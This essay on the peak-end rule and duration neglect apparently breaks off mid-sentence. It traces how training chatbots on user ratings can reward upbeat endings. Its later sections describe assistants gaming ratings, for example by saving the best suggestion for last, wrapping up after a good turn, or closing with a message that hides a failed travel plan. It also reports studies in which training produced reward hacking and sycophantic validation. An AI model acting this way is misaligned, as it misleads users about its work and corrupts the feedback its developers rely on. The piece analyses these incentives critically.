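*Living, and thinking about it* (Kahneman and Riis, 2005) describes a music lover who listens happily to a long symphony until a scratch near the end of the disc makes a shocking noise. People often say that such an ending ruined the whole experience. Kahneman and Riis reply that it ruined only the memory, because the listener had already enjoyed half an hour of music. By the same reasoning, if someone has been frustrated for forty minutes, a charming goodbye cannot undo that frustration.

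*Back to Bentham?* gives this view a mathematical basis. Besides the two conditions behind temporal monotonicity, the proof requires that replacing one part of an episode with a part of higher total value always improves the whole, whatever comes before or after. Given these conditions and a technical assumption about continuity, Kahneman and colleagues prove that the total value of episodes must rank them in the same order as

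∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where u(t) is the momentary rating at time t and v converts ratings into amounts of value. The conversion is necessary because someone who rates one pain at 8 and another at 4 may not mean that the first is twice as bad. A neutral moment has a value of zero, and a higher rating never has a lower value. If giving two episodes the same boost for the same length of time also never changes which is better, v drops out, and the total is simply the area under the curve of momentary ratings.

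The conditions also explain why the last moment gets no extra weight. Because neutral stretches add nothing, a pleasant minute with a neutral one before or after it is worth as much as the pleasant minute alone, so its value is the same early or late. The condition about replacing parts extends this to episodes in which the other minutes are not neutral.

This makes it hard for a short closing to make up for a long, unpleasant conversation. If a user is mildly annoyed for 39 minutes and pleased for one, the total is positive only if the pleasure is more than 39 times as strong as the average annoyance.

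Kahneman and Riis use lottery wins to show how the order of events can matter even if the order of feelings does not. Winning $1,000 and then $1,000,000 is better than winning them in the reverse order, because $1,000 no longer excites a new millionaire. But suppose $100,000 would feel as good to the new millionaire as $1,000 would have felt before. Then winning $1,000 followed by $1,000,000 would have the same total value as winning $1,000,000 followed by $100,000, which doesn't seem unreasonable.

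Kahneman and colleagues say their analysis applies only after a separate value judgment that experienced utility is the relevant standard. They do not claim that feelings are all that matters in life. The standard fits a painful medical examination well, but it fits trip planning less well, because the user wants a plan that works and would probably put up with a dull conversation to get it.

### Can the order of events matter in itself?

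In *Well-Being and Time* (1991), the philosopher David Velleman compares a life that begins with a deprived childhood and ends with success and a peaceful retirement to one that begins with a blissful childhood and ends in misery. Each moment of one life matches an equally good moment of the other, so the totals are equal. Velleman thinks most people would still consider the improving life better. If they are right, a life's value doesn't depend only on how good its moments are in total.

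A defender of adding could answer that people don't really accept that the sums are equal, perhaps because they assume that joy and misery are more intense in later life. Velleman doubts this. He thinks people asked to explain their preference would be more likely to say that a life that improves is better than one that gets worse, other things being equal.

Velleman's own explanation is that later events change the meaning of earlier ones. After years of struggle, a politician might win high office, or might win the lottery and retire. Even if both outcomes brought the same happiness, the election would make the hard years a good investment, while the lottery win would make them superfluous. Similarly, ten troubled years of marriage seem less of a waste if the couple eventually become happy together than if they divorce and one of them becomes just as happy with someone else.

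This argument gives the peak-end rule less support than it might seem to. Velleman suspects that a politician who knew nothing else about their life would not much care whether ten years of success came in their thirties or their fifties. Kahneman and Riis make nearly the same point about a woman of 60 who was much happier in one earlier decade than in another, and see no compelling reason to care which decade came first. Both sides therefore doubt that a good moment is worth more merely because it comes late. They disagree about whether a record of feelings contains everything that matters. Velleman thinks an ending can deserve extra weight because it resolves or redeems what came before, but a cheerful goodbye usually does not do this.

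Richard Kraut, in a chapter also called *Well-Being and Time*, replies that the story of a life should count only when it affects the person's experience. The election would then be better than the lottery win only if the politician felt the difference, for example as pride. Velleman's examples assume there is no such difference, so the dispute depends on intuitions about cases that nobody could observe. Those intuitions may be weaker for a forty-minute chat than for a career or a marriage.

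### What people's ratings of lives can show

Ordinary people do judge lives by their endings. Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001), in *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, found that people rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly as better than one with extra years that were only mildly pleasant. They called this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died at 24. People also rated a terrible life as more desirable if it had extra years that were only moderately bad. Adding milder years in the middle of a life had a weaker effect than adding them at the end, so people were not simply averaging.

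But these ratings are poor evidence about what is good for people, because the participants also neglected duration. According to *Life as a Story*, Margin Notes' summary of a chapter by Kahneman, doubling a happy life from 30 to 60 years did not change how desirable people thought it was. If the ratings were right, a happy person would lose nothing by dying at 30 instead of 60, which few people would accept about their own life.

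In *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives*, Rozin and Stellar (2009) went further and varied what happened after a person's death. They asked 68 students to rate 18 short life stories on scales from 0 to 100. In one, Alex discovers a drug that cures a painful disease and dies a hero. Another version adds that the drug later turns out to cause birth defects. In a second pair of stories, José dies in prison as a traitor, and in the longer version his country later honours him as a hero.

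| Life | Rating | Story ends at death | Story continues after death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex, drug discoverer | How good the life was | 86.0 | 57.9 |
| Alex, drug discoverer | Total happiness in the life | 84.8 | 71.7 |
| José, political prisoner | How good the life was | 24.6 | 46.1 |
| José, political prisoner | Total happiness in the life | 30.0 | 38.8 |

Velleman could defend the changes in how good the lives seemed. Alex wanted to cure diseases, and the later discovery means that this work did more harm than good. The changes in the happiness ratings are harder to defend, because Alex's and José's feelings were the same. Rozin and Stellar suggest that the students' overall impression of each story may have spread to their happiness ratings, or that some students did not take "happiness" to mean feelings added up over a lifetime. Either way, people asked how much happiness a life contained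 may partly be rating how it turned out.

### Memories as guides to later choices

Memories also matter because people use them to decide what to do next. *Back to Bentham?* illustrates this with a patient who has severe amnesia and owns two toasters, one of which gives a painful electric shock. Each morning the patient has forgotten the shock and has no reason to avoid that toaster. Someone with a normal memory would learn to avoid it, but normal memories can also mislead. Kahneman and Riis describe a study by Wirtz and colleagues in which people's wish to repeat a holiday depended on how much they remembered enjoying it. How much they had enjoyed it at the time did not predict that wish.

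Kahneman had earlier treated ratings of life satisfaction as flawed measures of how happy people's moments were, but he gives up that position in his chapter with Riis. Kahneman and Riis argue that these ratings matter in their own right, because they influence decisions and because people care deeply about the story of their lives. The two still want researchers to measure experience separately, since satisfaction ratings do not reveal it accurately enough.

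Alexandrova (2005), in *Subjective well-being and Kahneman's 'objective happiness'*, points out that momentary reports leave out relevant information that people get only in retrospect. A user who enjoys planning a trip doesn't yet know whether the trains will connect.

People who favour adding up moments can accommodate much of this by adding over a longer period. Remembering is an experience too, and *Back to Bentham?* allows a safari and the later evenings of slides and stories to count as one outcome. An extra minute of mild pain could then be worthwhile if it spared a patient hours of unpleasant memories. The better memory would be valuable for the feelings and choices it led to.

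### May a doctor add pain to improve a memory?

Most of the students in the cold-water experiment chose to repeat the trial with more pain, which Kahneman and colleagues consider a mistake. None of the students mentioned an advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile. The researchers also doubt that, after 60 seconds in the water, a student would refuse a dry towel to stay in while the water slowly warmed. One student, after comparing how long the two trials had lasted, muttered that the choice didn't seem to make much sense.

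Kahneman and colleagues then ask whether a doctor may add a period of diminishing pain to a procedure if its only benefit is a better memory. They expect that few patients would agree in advance to suffer more for the sake of a memory. But patients who had been through both versions would generally choose the longer one, and people usually consider first-hand experience a better basis for consent than a description. However, that choice may itself come from a faulty way of judging the two procedures. The researchers do not say which preference should prevail, and suspect that there may be no straightforward answer.

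Philosophers disagree about this too. In *The choice between current and retrospective evaluations of pain*, Beardman (2000) discusses John Broome's view that it is wrong to add pain to satisfy someone's preference for a better ending. She argues that the preference need not be irrational. In *Our choice between actual and remembered pain and our flawed preferences*, Gustafson (2000) agrees, partly based on research on pain.

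According to *Back to Bentham?*, the doctors in the later colonoscopy trial did not tell patients about the added time. The trial therefore did not test whether patients would consent to it. Patients would have a better reason to agree if a gentler ending made them more likely to return for an examination they needed, but the trial's evidence for that was weak.

A friendly goodbye from a chatbot adds no pain, so most users would presumably welcome one. They might object if they knew it was meant to make them remember poor service as good. Users can't give informed consent to a closing that hides a failure, because the company would first have to tell them about it.

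### Four ways to close a conversation

Endings that improve a rating by the same amount can differ greatly in what they do for the user. In the trip-planning example, the last message might resolve the problem, console the user truthfully, be merely cheerful, or hide a failure:

| Closing | The experience | The memory | Later decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolves the problem | Relief at having a working plan | Better, for a good reason | Mostly well informed |
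| Consoles truthfully | Somewhat less unpleasant | Milder, but still includes the failure | The user knows to look for help elsewhere |
| Merely cheerful | A moment of pleasure | Possibly better than the experience was | Slightly biased towards coming back |
| Hides a failure | As pleasant as a real solution | Good until the user finds out | The user relies on a bad plan |

An ending that resolves the problem is good on either view of wellbeing, because it brings relief and turns the user's earlier corrections into steps towards a plan that works. But if people neglect duration when they remember an experience, the user may forget that the plan took forty minutes and go back to the chatbot when a railway website would have been quicker.

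Truthful consolation is closest to the gentler colonoscopy ending, because it makes a bad experience milder without changing the result. Suppose the chatbot cannot find a hotel within the user's budget. Its last message might acknowledge the wasted time, say plainly that the search failed, and give the number of the local tourist office. Velleman argues that learning from a misfortune keeps it from being a total loss, and a user who learns what the chatbot cannot do has gained something from the failed search.

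A cheerful closing by itself does little harm to any one user. Wishing someone a lovely trip doesn't misinform them about the plan or stop them from checking it. But if the goodbye makes the user remember the conversation as better than it was, they may return because of that memory, just as people in the holiday study wanted to repeat holidays they had enjoyed less than they remembered.

The worst closing is one that hides a failure. Suppose the plan leaves eight minutes to cross Paris between two stations, and the last message says everything is ready. The user feels as relieved as if the plan worked, so even a perfect record of their feelings during the conversation would not reveal the problem. Adding up the moments gives the right answer only if the total includes the missed train. After missing it, the user may well think the whole conversation was bad, much as the students thought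 less of Alex's life once they knew about the birth defects. But a rating given at the end of the chat would already have counted the conversation as a success.

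## Do ratings of chatbots and other software depend on how the session ends?

How a session ends probably affects what people think of software, but not reliably, and the evidence about chatbots is weak. In experiments that changed only the order of computer tasks, people sometimes preferred the order with the better ending, but often had no clear preference. Studies of chatbots have had conflicting results on whether later messages affect ratings more, and most of them used systems far less capable than current assistants.

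### The same tasks in a different order

Software makes it easier to separate the effect of an experience's ending from the effect of its average. The cold-water experiment made the ending milder by adding half a minute, which also lowered the average discomfort. On a computer, researchers can give people the same tasks in a different order, which changes the ending without changing the total or the average.

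Cockburn, Quinn and Gutwin (2015), in *Examining the Peak-End Effects of Subjective Experience*, used this approach with a tedious form. According to Kaku's *How Can the Peak-End Effect Help Users*, which describes the researchers' conference presentation, participants set 25 on-screen sliders to specified positions across five pages, with two sliders on an easy page and up to seven on a hard one. In an invented example, pages with 5, 5, 7, 6 and 2 sliders involve as much work as the same pages in reverse, but only the first order ends on an easy page.

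Participants then said which sequence they preferred. According to Kaku, they only slightly preferred a sequence with just an easy peak or just an easy ending, and the preference was large only when a sequence had both. The researchers later counted one of the three conditions as showing the predicted result.

Results for games were also mixed. In *Peak-End Effects on Player Experience in Casual Games* (2016), Carl Gutwin and colleagues rearranged the easy and hard parts of a pattern-matching game, a reaction game and a shootout game. The order strongly affected how challenging players remembered the games to be, but its effects on fun, enjoyment and wanting to play again varied. Some results supported the peak-end rule and others showed no clear effect, but none contradicted it.

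Only one of the eight conditions in the games research produced the predicted preference. At the usual 5% threshold, eight independent tests of a nonexistent effect would produce at least one significant result about a third of the time. Games are also an awkward test because many players like a challenge and may not consider an easy ending a good one.

Endings had a more consistent effect on ratings of online video. *Improving sense of Well-Being by managing memories of experience* (2016) describes two studies in which researchers varied the sequence of disruptions in videos and asked people to rate the technical quality. The ending affected ratings in both studies. The worst moment may also have affected ratings in the first, but the second found no such effect once the researchers separated it from the effect of the sequence. These results are relevant to satisfaction surveys because people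 were asked how well the service worked, not how they felt.

The clearest evidence that order matters comes from *The Effects of Interaction Sequencing on User Experience and Preference* (Cockburn, Quinn and Gutwin, 2017). Participants dragged objects onto targets on a screen. In the pleasant version, the object snapped to a grid aligned with the target, which made the task quicker. In the unpleasant version, the grid was misaligned, so participants had to drop the object and pick it up again while holding down a key. A neutral version had no snapping. Participants completed two sequences of the same tasks in different orders, then chose which sequence they would rather repeat.

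In the first experiment, with 46 people, preferences leaned towards the sequences with better endings, but the only statistically significant result was that people rated frustration and satisfaction worse when the unpleasant tasks came last than when they came first. The second experiment, with 73 people, made the good and bad tasks more distinct and tested beginnings and endings separately. Good and bad endings both significantly affected people's choices, but good and bad beginnings did not.

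Both sequences contained the same tasks, so people who averaged them would have had no reason to prefer either one. A preference for improvement could still explain part of the result, because a sequence that ends with its best tasks tends to improve.

Cockburn and colleagues suggest that earlier results were mixed because computer tasks arouse weaker feelings than the painful experiences in many psychology experiments. The stronger result in their second experiment fits this explanation. If they are right, a chatbot's mildly pleasant goodbye may have little effect on the user.

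### Do later messages count for more?

Researchers can reorder a set of sliders, but reordering a conversation changes its meaning, so they have instead compared ratings of individual messages with a rating of the whole conversation.

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, paid online workers to chat with one of four chatbots. The workers played a character described in two sentences and always began with "Hi!". They marked whether each of the chatbot's six messages was engaging, human-like or interesting, then rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 on similar qualities. There were about 70 conversations per chatbot.

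The researchers fitted a model of the form

final score = a + b₁r₁ + b₂r₂ + … + b₆r₆ + error,

where r₁ is the worker's rating of the first message, r₂ the rating of the second, and so on. Each b shows how much the final score tends to rise with the rating of that message when the other five stay the same. The later messages generally had larger values of b, and Smith and colleagues suggest that workers may have remembered them better.

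This is the most direct evidence that the later part of a chat matters more, but other explanations are plausible. Workers gave both kinds of rating on the same screen, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the ratings more alike. Workers who wanted to be consistent would probably find it easiest to match the marks they had just given. The first messages were also often greetings, which reveal little about a chatbot's quality. By the sixth message, workers may have been partly judging the whole conversation, as train passengers partly summed up their journey in their last ratings.

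The study also provides little evidence about goodbyes, because the chat stopped after six messages from each side, whether or not the conversation had reached a natural end. The larger weights therefore look more like a recency effect than an effect of how the conversation ended.

A study of conversational search, in which people search by asking questions in a chat, seems to point the other way. For *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2024), Chu, Ai and colleagues collected 1,131 conversations in which 51 users asked about things they actually wanted to know. The 25 "assistants" were people who imitated an AI system and used search engines to find answers. After each conversation, users rated every turn and then the whole conversation. Outside annotators also rated some conversations.

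The researchers predicted a user's overall rating from a weighted sum of the turn ratings, with weights that depended on each turn's position. The predictions were better when early turns had more weight. The turn ratings apparently came from the outside annotators, since the researchers attribute another result of the same analysis to annotators' low ratings being less credible. The finding therefore concerns how well an outsider's ratings of each turn predict the user's overall rating, rather than how users weigh their own feelings.

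The gain from using position was also small. In the main test, a model had to pick which of two conversations the same user had found more satisfying:

| Source of the turn ratings | Correct when all turns count equally | Correct when weights depend on position |
|---|---|---|
| Outside annotators | 64.6% | 67.1% |
| The users themselves | 86.3% | 87.4% |

Neither improvement was statistically significant. The plain average of users' own ratings already predicted their overall opinion well, so accounting for each rating's position in the conversation could add little. But Chu and colleagues warn that users rated every turn immediately before rating the whole conversation, so they may have based the overall rating on the turn ratings they had just given.

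Another reason early turns might matter more in search is that the first reply may often have dealt with the main question. These conversations had only about three replies each, and a later one might have been no more than "My pleasure to help you."

In a search conversation, the user also decides when to stop. Chu and colleagues assume that a user continues only if they still have patience and don't yet have what they need:

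chance of continuing = patience × (1 − satisfaction),

where both patience and satisfaction are probabilities. A conversation can therefore end because it succeeded or because the user gave up. When the researchers used this idea with the annotators' turn ratings, their best model picked the right conversation 70.1% of the time. With the users' own ratings, it brought no significant improvement.

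The effect of endings is harder to measure when users choose when to stop. If they leave as soon as they get a useless answer, unsatisfying conversations will tend to end badly even if the last message has no special influence on the rating. Smith and colleagues' study avoided that problem by using chats of a fixed length.

### Voices and delays

Other evidence comes from the Alexa Prize, a competition in which university teams build "socialbots", chatbots for casual conversation. Members of the public talk to the socialbots through Amazon's voice assistant and can rate the conversation when it ends. Unlike paid workers, these users chose to have the conversation and did not have to stop and rate each message.

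Cho, Shbita and colleagues (2021), in *Viola*, used software to estimate from users' voices how positive they felt towards the assistant, how positive they felt in general and how intense their emotions were. None of these estimates had a visible relationship with the ratings. The results were nearly the same whether the team used the average, highest or lowest score in a conversation, and when they repeated the analysis using only the last one to three turns.

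Neither the best and worst moments nor the average predicted anything, probably because the software measured users' feelings poorly or because there was too little variation to detect. Cho and colleagues had the voice scores for only 12 days and describe the analysis as preliminary. They add that their system changed little during that time, so users' experiences may not have differed enough for the software to measure. If the estimates were accurate, the result would be strong evidence against both the peak-end rule and averaging.

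The team also checked whether slow replies lowered ratings and found no noticeable relationship, even when they looked only at the last one or two turns. They conclude that speed didn't matter much as long as no reply took 10 seconds and the average delay stayed below 3.5 seconds. But a slightly slow final reply is a minor annoyance, so this result doesn't show that a much worse ending wouldn't lower ratings.

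### A socialbot that learned to say goodbye

The most relevant result comes from Tartan, a socialbot that a Carnegie Mellon University team entered in the 2018 competition. The rules required socialbots to stop without another word when Amazon's software detected that the user wanted to leave. But the software often failed to detect this, so people had trouble ending the conversation.

The team therefore added a goodbye script. If the user seemed to want to leave but Amazon's software hadn't reacted, Tartan asked whether they would like to stop, then exchanged pleasantries before ending the conversation. Users rated conversations with this ending 11% higher than those that Amazon's software cut off (Larionov, Kaden and colleagues, 2018, *Tartan*). If a typical rating was around 3 out of 5, that is about a third of a point.

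The team thinks that users' opinions depend heavily on what happened most recently, and that a positive ending made the whole conversation seem better and more natural. They argue that the script must have caused the difference because the two groups of conversations were otherwise indistinguishable. But they did not assign the endings at random, since each user's own words determined which ending they got. Someone who bluntly said "stop" was presumably more likely to trigger Amazon's software than someone who hinted that they had to go, and people who end a conversation gently may also give kinder ratings.

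Users' moods may have affected the ratings too. Tartan began by asking people how they were, and those who said they felt great rated the conversation more than 1.4 points higher than those who said they were unhappy. Happier people may have phrased their goodbyes differently, so that the script reached a more cheerful group. But mood is unlikely to explain the whole gap in ratings. To produce a difference of a third of a point, the share of unhappy users would have to be about 24 percentage points lower in one group than in the other, with users in great moods replacing them. That would be a large imbalance, given that users reported a great mood about seven times as often as an unhappy one.

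Even if the script raised ratings, warmth may not have been the reason. Conversations without the script ended abruptly, which may have seemed rude or like a malfunction. Both closings in the customer-service experiments were polite, so those experiments are a better test of the effect of extra warmth.

Tartan's results also differ from Viola's on users' feelings. Larionov and colleagues used people's words to estimate how positive they were, on a scale from −1 to 1, and found that a one-point increase went with a rating 0.33 points higher. People's words may reflect their satisfaction better than the sound of their voices does, or the software for analysing words may have worked better.

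### What is known about current assistants?

These socialbots predate current assistants. Tartan relied on scripts and on replies retrieved from databases, and Viola chose between the outputs of several small language models. The largest chatbots in the study by Smith and colleagues had about 2.7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Such systems often repeated themselves or lost track of the conversation, so users' ratings may have depended largely on whether the chatbot made sense. Current assistants make these mistakes much less often, which could leave more room for tone to influence ratings, but the older studies can't show whether it does.

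Some research on newer models bears on duration neglect. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?*, had 24 people put questions to two chatbots based on GPT-4. One answered immediately. The other first asked up to three, five or seven questions of its own, depending on the participant's group. People then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5:

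| Chatbot's questions before answering | Satisfaction, questions suited to discussion | Satisfaction, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.64 | 4.36 |
| Up to 3 | 3.44 | 4.13 |
| Up to 5 | 3.57 | 4.20 |
| Up to 7 | 4.33 | 4.17 |

Every conversation was meant to end with an answer, whatever its length. Extra length made little difference to satisfaction in most cases, as duration neglect would predict. The exception was people who asked something suited to discussion, who were more satisfied when the chatbot asked them seven questions than when it asked none. But the 4.33 is based on only 12 conversations, and a chatbot that knows more about the user may also give a better answer. Huang and colleagues did not vary the endings or ask for ratings of individual messages, so the study can't test the peak-end rule.

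*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger and more recent collection, which has ratings of individual messages. 115 Chinese speakers held 1,833 conversations with AI assistants about planning meals, gifts, trips or ways to learn a skill, and rated 8,060 of the assistants' messages from 1 to 5. The researchers used these ratings to check an AI judge that predicts how satisfied a particular person would be with a particular message.

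Wang and colleagues remark that a few key turns may dominate a user's final experience, but they do not test this. Participants answered questions about whole conversations, on matters such as memory and detail, but the researchers do not report an overall satisfaction score to compare with the ratings of individual messages. The second collection of conversations they used has satisfaction ratings for whole sessions but not for each turn.

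The ratings of individual messages were also retrospective, because participants gave them in a questionnaire after the conversation. By then they knew how it had turned out, and a good ending could have improved their opinion of earlier messages. An analysis of these ratings might then underestimate the ending's influence, because the scores for earlier messages would already include some of it.

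Another difficulty is the assistants' high quality. About 84% of the messages received a 4 or a 5, and conversations contained only 4.4 rated messages on average. When nearly every message is satisfactory, the average, best and last ratings are close together, so it takes a great many conversations to tell which of them predicts the overall rating.

Better ratings would still not show that a pleasant closing causes a higher score, because satisfied users may prompt warmer goodbyes. The recorded customer-service calls have the same problem. Testing for a causal effect would require an experiment in which real users talk with an assistant, receive a randomly chosen closing, and then rate their own conversations. The assistant would behave the same way until the closing, so any reliable difference in ratings would come from the closing. None of the studies described here did this. The drag-and-drop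 experiments controlled the order of events but involved no conversation, Tartan's users had real conversations but did not get their endings at random, and participants in the customer-service experiments rated other people's calls. The experiment would also need to include conversations in which the assistant failed, which the customer-service experiments left out.

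## Why would training on user ratings reward upbeat endings?

If users give the end of a conversation extra weight when they rate it, improving the last message raises the rating more than an equal improvement elsewhere. Training on those ratings then favours upbeat endings, even if nobody at the company wants them. The strength of this incentive depends on how the developer uses ratings in training and on how much weight users give to endings, which studies of real chats have not settled.

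### What is one better turn worth?

Suppose a conversation has ten turns, each made up of a user's message and the assistant's reply. The user would rate every turn at 6 out of 10 as it happened, except for one in the middle at 7. The average is 6.1 and the peak-end score is 6.5. Now suppose the assistant can improve one more turn from 6 to 7:

| How the user forms the rating | Before | Last turn improved | Another middle turn improved |
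|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all turns | 6.1 | 6.2 (+0.1) | 6.2 (+0.1) |
| Peak-end rule | 6.5 | 7.0 (+0.5) | 6.5 (no gain) |
| Half average, half peak-end | 6.3 | 6.6 (+0.30) | 6.35 (+0.05) |

Under the peak-end rule, a second good turn in the middle adds nothing, because the peak is already 7. The mixed rule in the last row includes the average because there is evidence that it matters too. Its equal weights are only illustrative, but with them the last turn counts six times as much as a middle one.

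More generally, let k be the weight on the peak-end score and n the number of turns. Improving a turn by one point, without exceeding the existing peak, raises the rating by

(1 − k)/n for a middle turn, and (1 − k)/n + k/2 for the last turn.

Even when k, the weight on the peak-end score, is only 0.1, a better last turn adds 0.14 points and a better middle turn adds 0.09. The ratio grows in longer conversations, because each middle turn becomes a smaller part of the average while the bonus for the ending stays the same. With forty turns and equal weights, a better last turn adds 21 times as much as a better middle one.

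The assistant can even raise its rating without improving any of its answers. If it moves the good turn from the middle to the end, the average stays at 6.1 but the peak-end score rises from 6.5 to 7. For example, an assistant that saved its best hotel suggestion for the last message would get a higher rating for the same suggestions.

These sums leave out how hard each improvement is to make. Improving an answer in the middle may require the assistant to get the train times right, while adding good wishes at the end takes one sentence. A last turn that completes the itinerary also counts the same in the formula as one that is merely pleasant, if the user enjoys them equally.

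### How the incentive reaches a model

The most direct route is a reward paid at the end of each conversation. The developer has the model hold several conversations from the same starting point, scores each one, and adjusts the model so that the messages in the better-scoring conversations become more likely. In a widely used method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the size of the adjustment depends on

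advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation.

Every message in a conversation gets the same advantage. *MICA* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2026) points out that a developer can use a score for a whole dialogue to judge whether it ended well, but not which turns helped.

If four conversations are identical except that one closes more warmly and gets a higher rating, that one has a positive advantage and the other three have negative ones. Because advantages are divided by the standard deviation of the ratings, the size of the gain hardly matters, and the warm conversation's advantage is about 1.7 whether the closing added half a point or a twentieth of a point. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that near-ties were magnified this way during training, and sets a minimum standard deviation to limit the effect. Real users' ratings vary for many other reasons,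 so a small benefit from warm closings would take many conversations to emerge.

A reward model trained on users' reactions could also favor upbeat endings. Because users typically give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, the messages with a thumbs-up will include many goodbyes. The reward model could learn that farewells and good wishes predict approval and give them high scores wherever they appear. Han and colleagues, whose reward model predicts heart reactions, warn that using it alone would put too much weight on positive tone.

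The type of reward model may also matter. In *Echo-N1* (2025), a project on empathetic dialogue, training against a reward model that outputs a single number led to severe reward hacking, while training against a generative reward model was stable. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes learning more directly from users, by training on real conversations and the feedback users write in them. A closing "thanks, that's perfect" might influence this training in a similar way to a thumbs-up.

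Selection is the third route. Suppose a company tests two versions of an assistant on live users, and the only difference is that one says goodbye more warmly. If the warmer goodbye raises ratings by just 0.05 points, and ratings have a standard deviation of 2, a test with about 25,000 ratings per version would usually detect the difference, and the company would release the warmer version. Selection can also happen one message at a time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a method in which the model writes several candidate replies and a reward model picks one. The more candidates the model writes, the more strongly the choice favours whatever the reward model scores highly.

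Training makes messages that tend to come with high scores more common, whatever the reason for the scores. It can therefore reward upbeat endings in any of these ways without anyone intending it to. The developer may only want satisfied users, and the model needs no plan to influence its ratings.

### Why comparisons of single replies are different

Much of the data for training assistants comes from annotators who see a prompt with two possible replies and choose the better one. A standard reward model learns from these choices by giving each reply a score r, so that

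chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point for A means a chance of about 73%.

Both replies come at the same point in the same conversation, and the annotator does not rate the conversation as a whole. There is no ending to exploit, because any extra weight for coming last would apply equally to both replies. (Each reply has a last sentence, and a cheerful one might help, but that is a much smaller matter.)

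Annotators can still prefer flattery. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve users' well-being, argues that affirming users' beliefs tends to score well in short-horizon evaluations. This rewards an assistant for being agreeable in general, but not especially at the end of a conversation.

### The assistant seldom knows which turn is last

Users can close the window at any time, so an assistant often cannot tell whether its next message will be the last. Suppose there is a chance p that the user will leave after this turn. In the ten-turn example with the mixed rule, improving the turn by one point has an expected gain of

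0.05 + 0.25p.

If p is 0.1, the expected gain is 0.075 points. After the user writes "thanks, that's everything", p might be 0.9, which would raise the expected gain to 0.275 points. The incentive is therefore strongest when the user has clearly signalled that they are leaving.

An assistant can also be cheerful in every turn, so that the conversation ends cheerfully whenever the user stops. If this raised all ten turns to 7, the mixed rating would rise from 6.3 to 7, a much larger gain than from a better ending alone. GRPO encourages this because it rewards every message in a highly rated conversation equally. But constant cheerfulness may not please users that much. In the customer-service experiments, an employee who was warm throughout got lower ratings than one who was warm at the start and end but businesslike in between.

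The assistant can also raise its rating by ending the conversation after a good turn. Suppose the good turn in the example is the fifth, and the assistant wraps up there. The average is then 6.2 and the peak-end score is 7, so the mixed rating is 6.6. A better tenth turn would have produced the same rating, but here the user has had only half the conversation. In the trip-planning case, the assistant might announce that everything is ready and wish the user a good journey before they think to ask about the tight connection.

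### RLVER, a design that pays for the final state

In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to comfort people. The only reward depended on how each conversation ended. Another language model played the users, each with a personality, a problem and a hidden aim, such as getting useful advice or hearing that they were not at fault.

After every reply, the simulator estimated how the user would feel and raised or lowered an emotion score, which ran from 0 to 100, by up to 10 points. A user whose score reached 100 could say thank you and goodbye. Conversations also ended if the score fell to 0 or if they reached a turn limit, which the paper gives as both eight and ten. The reward was the final emotion score divided by 100.

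This sounds like an invitation to finish on a high note, but the last message has less influence than it might seem to. The emotion score is a running total:

final score = starting score + the sum of the changes after each turn.

As long as the score stays between 0 and 100, a ten-point improvement in the first turn raises the reward as much as the same improvement in the last. A charming goodbye can add at most 0.1 to the reward and cannot make up for a conversation that has left the user miserable. Real users who follow the peak-end rule would give the ending far more weight.

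Still, the design ignores how long the user felt bad along the way. Here are two invented ten-turn conversations that both start at 50:

| Emotion score after each turn | Reward for the final score | Reward for the average score |
|---|---|---|
| 60, 70, then 80 for the last eight turns | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 50 for seven turns, then 60, 70, 80 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

RLVER's reward is the same for both conversations, while a reward based on the average score would be higher for the one that helped the user sooner. Averaging also weakens the incentive to improve the ending. Ten extra points in the last of ten turns would raise the average-based reward by only 0.01, while ten extra points gained in the first turn and kept until the end would raise it by 0.1.

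The training raised the model's score on a test with similar simulated users from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of conversations that ended with an emotion score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. Some of this gain may reflect what this type of simulated user likes, but the model's score for everyday chat, which the training did not cover, also rose from 37.8 to 62.1. Its score on a mathematics test barely changed.

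After training, the model also praised users more and showed deeper empathy, but it still rarely gave advice. Versions that did not have to write out their reasoning before replying tended to settle on generic reassurance such as "I'm here for you". Wang and colleagues counted these behaviours over whole conversations, so their results don't show whether the praise came mostly at the end.

They argue that the model did not game the reward, partly because it did not get its higher scores just by writing longer replies. But *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found another way to game a reward. In RLVER's training pool, 24.6% of the simulated users secretly wanted validation. The researchers repeated the training with different shares of these users, from zero to 50%, then tested the models on 1,000 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they were in the wrong.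 Other Reddit users had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

For every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of training users who sought validation, the model became 3 to 4 points more likely to tell an author who was at fault that they had done nothing wrong. With no such users, it stayed at the original model's rate of about 34%. Asking for honesty gave no measurable protection. The trained models could still distinguish authors who were at fault from those who weren't as well as before, but they endorsed both more readily.

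The problem came from what some of the users wanted, and rewarding the final emotional state was not the main cause. When the researchers replaced the emotion score with another model's rating of the whole dialogue, most of the effect remained. The new rating probably still reflected those users' reactions.

In the experiment, the model could not tell which users wanted validation, so it learned to validate everyone more. When the researchers stated each user's aim during training, the model learned to give validation mostly to those who wanted it. The experiment did not examine endings, but by analogy, an assistant that cannot tell which turn is last might become more cheerful in every turn, while one that can recognise a farewell might become more cheerful only at the end.

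### What changes when each turn earns credit?

Other experiments gave credit for individual turns. Zhu and colleagues also trained a model with simulated users and scored how each user felt at the end. A score of 0 meant the user was no better or worse off than at the start, and 100 meant a realistic good outcome. The original model scored −22.4. Training on the final state alone raised the score to −4.9, and adding credit for each turn raised it to +22.4.

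The turn credit did not change the goal, which was still a good final state. It only shifted credit within a conversation, towards the replies after which the user felt better:

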